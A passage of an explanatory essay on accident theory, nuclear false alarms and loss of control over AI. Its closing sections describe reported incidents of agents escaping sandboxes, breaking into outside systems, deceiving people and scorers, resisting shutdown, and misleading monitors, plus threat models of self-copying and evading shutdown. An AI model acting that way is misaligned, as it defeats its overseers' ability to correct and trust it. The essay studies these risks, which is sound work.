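4. The indicator light for the relief valve failed as well, so the operators did not know that the reactor was losing cooling water.

All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Each fault was ordinary, and the operators could have handled any one of them alone. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because it results from how the system is built, even if it happens very rarely.

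Perrow argued that adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems that meet both conditions if an accident would be extremely serious.

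Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, which would be complex, act quickly and face enemies trying to make them malfunction. On this view, accidents with such weapons may be unlikely but are inevitable over a long enough time, and nobody can predict their rate accurately.

Scharre's other argument, about the size of an accident, is more persuasive because it does not depend on Perrow being right. If a person has to approve each attack, they can stop the weapon after its first mistake. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same flaw could do so elsewhere.

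Scharre considers both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 normal accidents, but the term fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. Several small problems combined unexpectedly in the F/A-18 case, whereas the army already knew about the main technical faults in the Tornado case.

Scharre wants to keep a person in the loop wherever possible. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that this alone would not be enough, because more automation can give the person more work and a poorer understanding of what the machine is doing.

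### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious errors, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their main examples were US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. Karl Weick, who studied how organisations make sense of events, soon joined them.

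When a jet lands on an aircraft carrier, it catches a cable connected to a braking engine, which the crew must set for that aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the jet's hook, and one that is too light can let the jet roll into the sea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that the USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 of these landings by April 1987. They required about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Zero losses in a million settings is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three per million.

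The crew achieved this although many were about 20 years old and almost all of them left within 40 months. When someone announced a setting, as many as a dozen people could be listening for anything unusual. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if something looked wrong, and faced no punishment for a false alarm. Roberts adds in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that decisions in an emergency passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank.

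Setting the brakes correctly is only one part of running a carrier. Around the same time, the Enterprise ran aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of a demanding exercise. Dulac and colleagues point out that landing on a carrier has a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

They also argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are loosely coupled, and so are not counterexamples to Perrow's theory. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. Rochlin and colleagues describe carriers as working under severe time pressure, but agree that air traffic controllers deliberately stay well away from the limits.

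If Dulac and colleagues are right, the two schools disagree less than they seem to. Slack makes a system safer, and a good organisation protects its slack even when that is expensive or inconvenient. Zurich's controllers had lost much of their slack on the night of the Überlingen collision.

The Berkeley group also chose its cases because they had succeeded, as Roberts acknowledges. If 1,000 organisations each have a 50% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster, about 500 will have clean records, and some of their habits will look like the reason. The carriers' habits probably help, but the carrier studies cannot show how much. OpenAI has since adopted a similar habit by making a pause the default after a severe alert.

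### Sagan's test and the trouble with testing

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had enormous resources, strict discipline and strong reasons to prevent accidents. According to Robertson's review, also called *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan studied the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. He used later events, such as a 1973 nuclear alert, to check whether the military had learned from its mistakes.

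Sagan found a series of close calls, including false alarms, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, says he drew on formerly classified archives, so the military's record had looked better in public than it was.

Close calls are hard to interpret because either safeguards or luck may have prevented the disaster. Sagan also picked some of the stranger and more notable events, while the Berkeley group picked successes. Sagan's question about learning is useful because it has a clearer answer. If the same kind of error keeps recurring after people have investigated it, the risk is not falling in the way needed to make an eventual accident less than certain.

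Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, thinks both theories are weak. Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are too poorly defined to tell which ones. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that even Three Mile Island was a failure of management. In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins finds it impossible to identify real high-reliability organisations on which to test the rival school's ideas.

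A theory with such vague concepts is hard to refute. Silvast and Kelman (2013) give two reasons in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* If a plant runs safely for 40 years, a supporter of Perrow can reply that the accident is still to come. And if an accident doesn't seem to fit the theory, someone can redraw the boundary of "the system" until it does. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory, because designers often behave as if it were false.

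Hopkins's own explanation has a similar weakness, since after any accident investigators can usually find a message that never reached the right person. Perrow's idea would be easier to test if it claimed that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents per hour of use than simpler or more loosely coupled systems that do the same job. That claim would also be more useful to someone choosing between two designs.

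### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accepts that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but denies that they make accidents inevitable. Leveson, Dulac and their colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups and extra safety devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, add slack or make dangerous combinations of actions impossible. They don't have to predict every cause of an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink.

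An accident can also happen when no part is broken. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a false signal. The software interpreted this as a landing, as its programmers had been told it should, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft fell and was destroyed. Its legs and software had both worked as designed, so a backup of either would not have prevented the crash.

In Leveson's model, STAMP, safety is a matter of control, and accidents happen because designers, operators or managers have not adequately constrained what the whole system can do. For the lander, the constraint would have been to keep the engines running until it reached the ground. Engineers could have enforced this by discarding any landing signal that arrived while the legs were unfolding. Similarly, the redesigned MCAS is constrained never to push harder than a pilot can counter, whatever its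 sensor readings.

The approach works only if somebody thinks of the right constraint and is willing to pay for it. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often have to work without full understanding. NASA knew for two decades that foam was breaking off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank but could not fully explain or stop it. The Shuttle had just over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, and more than 3,000 of them flew with waivers for unresolved problems.

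Leveson's account shows that designers can prevent whole classes of accident, including some whose exact causes they did not foresee, but it does not show that they can eliminate failure.

### What no program can check

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical proof that people cannot make powerful AI safe. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a machine that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. They ask whether another program could check the machine's actions in advance and block any that would harm people.

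Suppose there is a checker that accepts any program with any input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether running the program on that input would do harm. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Take any harmless program T and write a new program that runs T first and does something harmful if T finishes.
2. The new program does harm if T eventually stops, and does no harm if T runs forever. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether T stops.
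3. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program and input, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. The checker therefore cannot exist.

Turing proved by contradiction that no program can always predict whether other programs will stop. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

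The proof is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to check particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Programmers can also write code that is easier to check, and researchers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its design.

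Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such proofs work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt the method could extend to a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program and takes the state of the world as input. CSER replies that designers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That seems possible in principle, but nobody has shown how to do it, and CSER itself warns that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice.

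The proof also requires the checker to give a correct answer every time. A more cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless and block everything else. It would reject some useful programs, but it would never approve a harmful one, as long as its definition of harm was right.

Engineers can also avoid analysing the complicated program. If every order from a trading program has to pass through a small, separate program that enforces a $2 million limit, they need only prove that the small program works and that no order can bypass it. The limit then holds whatever the trading program does. Carey recommends a simple, separate shutdown module for the same reason.

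A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Dulac and colleagues say that most accidents involving software stem from mistakes in its requirements. A valid proof that the Mars lander's software met its requirements would not have prevented the crash.

### What testing cannot show

Testing does not need a complete list of requirements, because it can reveal problems nobody thought of. But it cannot establish that a failure is extremely rare. Butler and Finelli showed this in 1993 for a rate of one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), which is roughly the standard that regulators apply to faults that could destroy an airliner.

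By the same calculation as for driverless taxis and deaths, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets this standard. That is about 342,000 years of continuous running, or 342 years for a thousand copies.

Backups can make a system reliable enough only if their failures are almost entirely independent. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could test each system separately in a reasonable time. But if even one failure in 100 affects both, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate of once in a billion hours.

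To meet the target, no more than about one failure in 10,000 can affect both systems. Showing this by testing would require observing about 30,000 failures of one system without finding any that the other shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would again take 3 billion hours.

None of this means the systems are dangerous. A system may fail only once in a billion hours, but tests alone cannot prove it. The evidence has to come partly from the design, such as a proof or a physical limit on what the system can do. Testing works well for less demanding standards, and Waymo's mileage is already enough to show a large reduction in serious injuries.

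### Changing the odds and the size of a failure

| Argument | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with discretion can choose wrongly | Failure is always possible | Whether people would do better |
| Perrow and Scharre on complexity and tight coupling | Failure is certain given enough use, if the risk persists | How long it will take |
| High-reliability organisations | Serious failure can be rare | Whether this is possible without slack |
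| Sagan's close calls | Serious failure was likely enough to matter for US nuclear weapons | How likely it is elsewhere |
| Leveson on constraints | Good design can make serious failure less likely | Hazards that nobody thinks of |
| The halting problem | No checker can be right about every program | Whether a particular program is safe |
| The limits of testing | Tests alone cannot show that failure is extremely rare | How rare it actually is |

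No argument here shows that serious failure is likely in every autonomous system. The likelihood of serious failure in a particular system depends on how often people use it, how often it goes wrong and how much harm each failure does.

Some design choices mainly make failure less likely. A simpler system has fewer unexpected interactions, and a backup helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the original. Others, such as a spending cap, a delay before deletion or a safe state, mainly limit the damage from a failure, even when nobody knows what caused it.

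Finishing a task and avoiding harm can conflict. A driverless taxi that stops whenever it is unsure will leave more trips unfinished, but it may kill fewer people. Dulac and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability, which means doing the specified job, from safety.

Releasing an update gradually limits the damage from a shared fault. Suppose an update makes each car illegally pass a school bus once every ten weeks, and the company takes two weeks to notice and withdraw it. A fleet of 3,000 cars would commit about 600 violations in that time. If the company updated only 30 cars at first, they would commit about six. But if the fault appeared only once in 1,000 weeks of driving, those 30 cars would take almost eight months on average to reveal it, and by then the company would probably have updated all the others.

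## Failures that cannot be undone: nuclear false alarms and loss of control over AI

When people can undo a mistake, they limit its harm and learn from it. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway put a 48-hour delay on all deletions. The deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes were permanent, but regulators could still ground the aircraft and Boeing could still redesign MCAS. An all-out nuclear war could destroy the people and institutions needed to make such fixes, while a permanent loss of control over AI might leave them in place but without the power to act.

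Suppose a new machine has a 90% chance of working well, in which case it brings a benefit of 1 a year for 20 years. If it works badly, people find out after a year, and their total loss is 5 if they can switch back or 100 if they cannot. They can start using it now, or they can first spend a year on tests that reveal whether it works, but lose a year's benefit.

| Expected value | Start now | Test for a year first |
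|---|---|---|
| People can switch back | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| People cannot switch back | 8 | 17.1 |

If people can switch back, they should start now and correct the machine if necessary. If they cannot, testing first is worth more than twice as much, even though the machine and the odds are the same. Real tests are less informative, but one that caught only half of the bad machines would still be worth 12.1.

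Permanent failures are also hard to learn about. People usually estimate how often a machine fails by counting its failures, but if the first failure could be permanent, they can only count the years without one. Washington and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have never used them on each other. By the calculation used for driverless taxis, 77 years without a nuclear war are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk anywhere from near zero to 3.9%. Researchers therefore study false alarms to see how far each one got and what stopped it.

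### From a warning to a decision

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, watches for missile attacks on North America. In 1980, satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars tracked the missile. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon, a backup centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These command posts also received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, so they could check NORAD's analysis against that data.

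Officers assessed a warning in a series of conference calls, each with more senior people than the last. After two false alarms in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives the number of calls between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Type of call | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
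| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | The president and all senior staff | 0 |

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union, and one from a submarine could take much less.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

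On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display. The collection describes press reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake as a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

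The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the checks on the warning to President Jimmy Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). More than 200 of the missiles had supposedly come from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing. The satellites had detected no launches either. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds, and a threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

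NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Brown assured Carter that nobody had put nuclear forces on higher alert, and concluded that the system corrects its errors before they spread dangerously. Carter wrote on the memo that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately". A Carter aide complained that it was "not possible to figure out what happened" from Brown's explanation, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Policy*, a collection of papers from the period.

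### June 1980: a chip that printed twos

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. Hart and Goldwater describe the night of 3 June, and Brown's account to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), gives more of the numbers and timings.

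1. At 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch.
2. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen began to show 2,020 missiles.
4. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. It later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.
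5. NORAD confirmed that there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post then took off anyway, because its crew was following the procedure for a threat assessment conference.
6. The conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

A real land-based missile could have landed before the conference ended, but officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts.

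Engineers changed the software to catch the error, but it came back on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the others. Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious". He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

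Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. The GAO, Congress's audit office, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both may be right, because a diplomatic crisis is far less serious than a launch. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested to Carter that such errors carried "a tremendous danger".

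In a well-known story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 a.m. and told that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's staff, who had heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive connects it with the November 1979 false alarm, but the hour and the missile counts fit the June 1980 one better, so somebody may have confused the two.

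### September 1983: Petrov and the satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, then reported several more a few minutes later. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but they could not see any missiles in the satellite's pictures. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

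Petrov had other reasons for doubt. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, and the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. The satellite system had been in service for only nine months, and false alarms were common.

Podvig thinks that Petrov made a good decision but that catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" in any case, whereas the popular story is that Petrov saved the world. Three more command centres ranked above his, and the computer's alarm had apparently reached the highest, at the General Staff, automatically. If the officers there had believed it, they would have called the country's leaders, who could have issued a preliminary command. This would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but would not have launched anything. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before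 deciding whether to retaliate. Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack, so the Soviets had less reason to hurry than the Americans did.

The evidence for all this is thin. There are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, and much of what people know about that night comes from interviews with Petrov. No reliable record shows how many minutes he had. Podvig's conclusion rests on what the procedures required, and frightened leaders do not always follow them. But two earlier false alarms also support his conclusion. In 1978, the commander of a radar site ran a training program to impress a visiting official, and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese attack. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In 1979, operators were using the path of a US missile for calibration, and a computer treated it as a real attack.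 Neither alarm led anyone to begin the launch procedure.

### Was a person decisive?

People judged correctly in all three cases, but in the two American ones they relied more on good evidence than on unusual wisdom. The radars and satellites, which the faulty computer could not affect, had detected nothing. A simple program that compared NORAD's numbers with the sensor data could also have rejected both alarms. If the officers had seen only NORAD's display, they would have been in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

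Petrov's doubts are harder to program. The satellite's picture was a separate check of sorts, but a programmer might not have thought to have the system ask why anyone would attack with so few missiles. In another Soviet incident, in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. The staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake. If every centre had instead run the same program, written to obey valid orders, all of them would have gone on alert.

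The officers stayed calm partly because these alarms all came on ordinary days. Scott Sagan, whose study of US nuclear weapons found a series of close calls, argues that the officers might have reacted more strongly during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles.

### Promises to keep people in charge of launches

The Soviet Union considered a system, often called the Dead Hand, that might have launched missiles without a human decision if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. According to Podvig, the idea never had enough support, and the system never operated that way. A backup command post could send launch orders if the leaders were dead, but somebody there would have had to assess the situation.

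On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have a broader policy of human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands human control over nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a launch decision by themselves.

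General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and this one lacks the support of the states with the most weapons. The United Nations reported that the draft passed in committee by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation had objected to a separate resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime".

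A promise about the launch decision also fails to address most of what went wrong in 1979 and 1980, when the warnings were wrong. If an AI system combined the data from every sensor into one assessment, a president could keep sole authority to launch and still have no independent way to check that assessment. The French and British wording handles this better because it covers the information behind the decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard would be to keep at least one source of raw sensor data that bypasses the AI.

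Meanwhile, Russia has loosened its stated policy. Its 2020 doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, without waiting for an explosion. Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep opponents guessing, and that the basic procedures have not changed. If they have, there would be fewer chances to stop a false alarm from leading to a launch.

### Two ways to lose control of AI for good

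The faulty chip at NORAD could not make the radars confirm its error or stop officers from calling each other. A capable AI system might try to do both if it understood that people were about to correct it. It might do so even if it did not care about its own survival, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the system is switched off.

The loss of control would be permanent only if people remained unable or unwilling to shut the system down. The system might copy itself to computers that its developers do not control, obtain enough computing power to keep running, and evade people's attempts to find it. Or people might depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

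*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that does not require any machine to rebel. It argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil money, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they depend less on taxing them.

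Replacing people with AI could lead to further replacement. A company that replaces its staff can undercut its competitors, so they do the same. As wealth moves to the owners of AI, or to AI systems that manage that wealth, they can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. By the time most people object, they may have lost the bargaining power that came from being needed.

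One objection is that people who lose their jobs could still vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that political rights would be enough, because the same pressures would weaken the institutions that protect those rights. They identify a real change in incentives, but they don't show how far or how fast it would go. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is air defence, where operators lost much of their role over decades without an open debate, according to Bode and Watts.

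### How likely experts think it is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. When the report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ways.

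Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very capable system can do great harm only if it has access to important things, and that people can restrict this access with audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. A system that pursued its goals in a disastrously literal way, they argue, would fail at small jobs first, so nobody would trust it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment very speculative, but they worry about inequality and concentrated power, so they share some ground with Kulveit and colleagues.

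Both sides can find support in the agent incidents of July 2026. A sceptic could agree with Nguyen and colleagues that they look like security failures with known remedies, such as the monitors that OpenAI already had. The dangerous behaviour also appeared during testing, before the research model had any important job, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

Someone more worried would point out that OpenAI did not use well-known remedies even after weeks of warnings. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it from inside a developer's own tests. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also do well at small jobs without being trustworthy in large ones. The incidents suggest that ordinary controls work but that companies can't be relied on to use them.

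### What has happened and what has not

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Agents use means they recognise as forbidden | Yes, in OpenAI's tests |
| Agents leave a sandbox and break into outside systems | Yes, in OpenAI's tests |
| Agents recruit one another | Yes, in tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Agents deceive people | Yes, when one used invented identities to pressure a programmer, though OpenAI's agents mainly tried to fool an automated scorer |
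| Models continue after a shutdown warning | Yes, in experiments with a harmless task, though clearer instructions largely prevented it |
| A model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there | Not in the July 2026 incidents |
| A model withstands a determined effort to shut it down | No known case |
| People hand over a role and lose the ability to take it back | Partly, in fields such as air defence |
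| Governments stop serving people because AI has made them unnecessary | No known case |

The number of steps already taken toward loss of control is a poor measure of how close it is, because the later steps may be much harder. An agent that breaks into a server for a few hours has not shown that it could survive for months while its developer, the server's owner and the police all tried to remove it. But people might have no chance to learn from the later steps.

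The nuclear record shows that the first steps towards a disaster can occur many times without the disaster following. Of 147 possible threats in 18 months, four reached a threat assessment conference and none reached the president. Those warnings stopped early largely because officers had evidence from sources other than the faulty machine. Overseers of AI agents do not always have such independent evidence, and the monitors that accepted Mythos 5's version of events had none.
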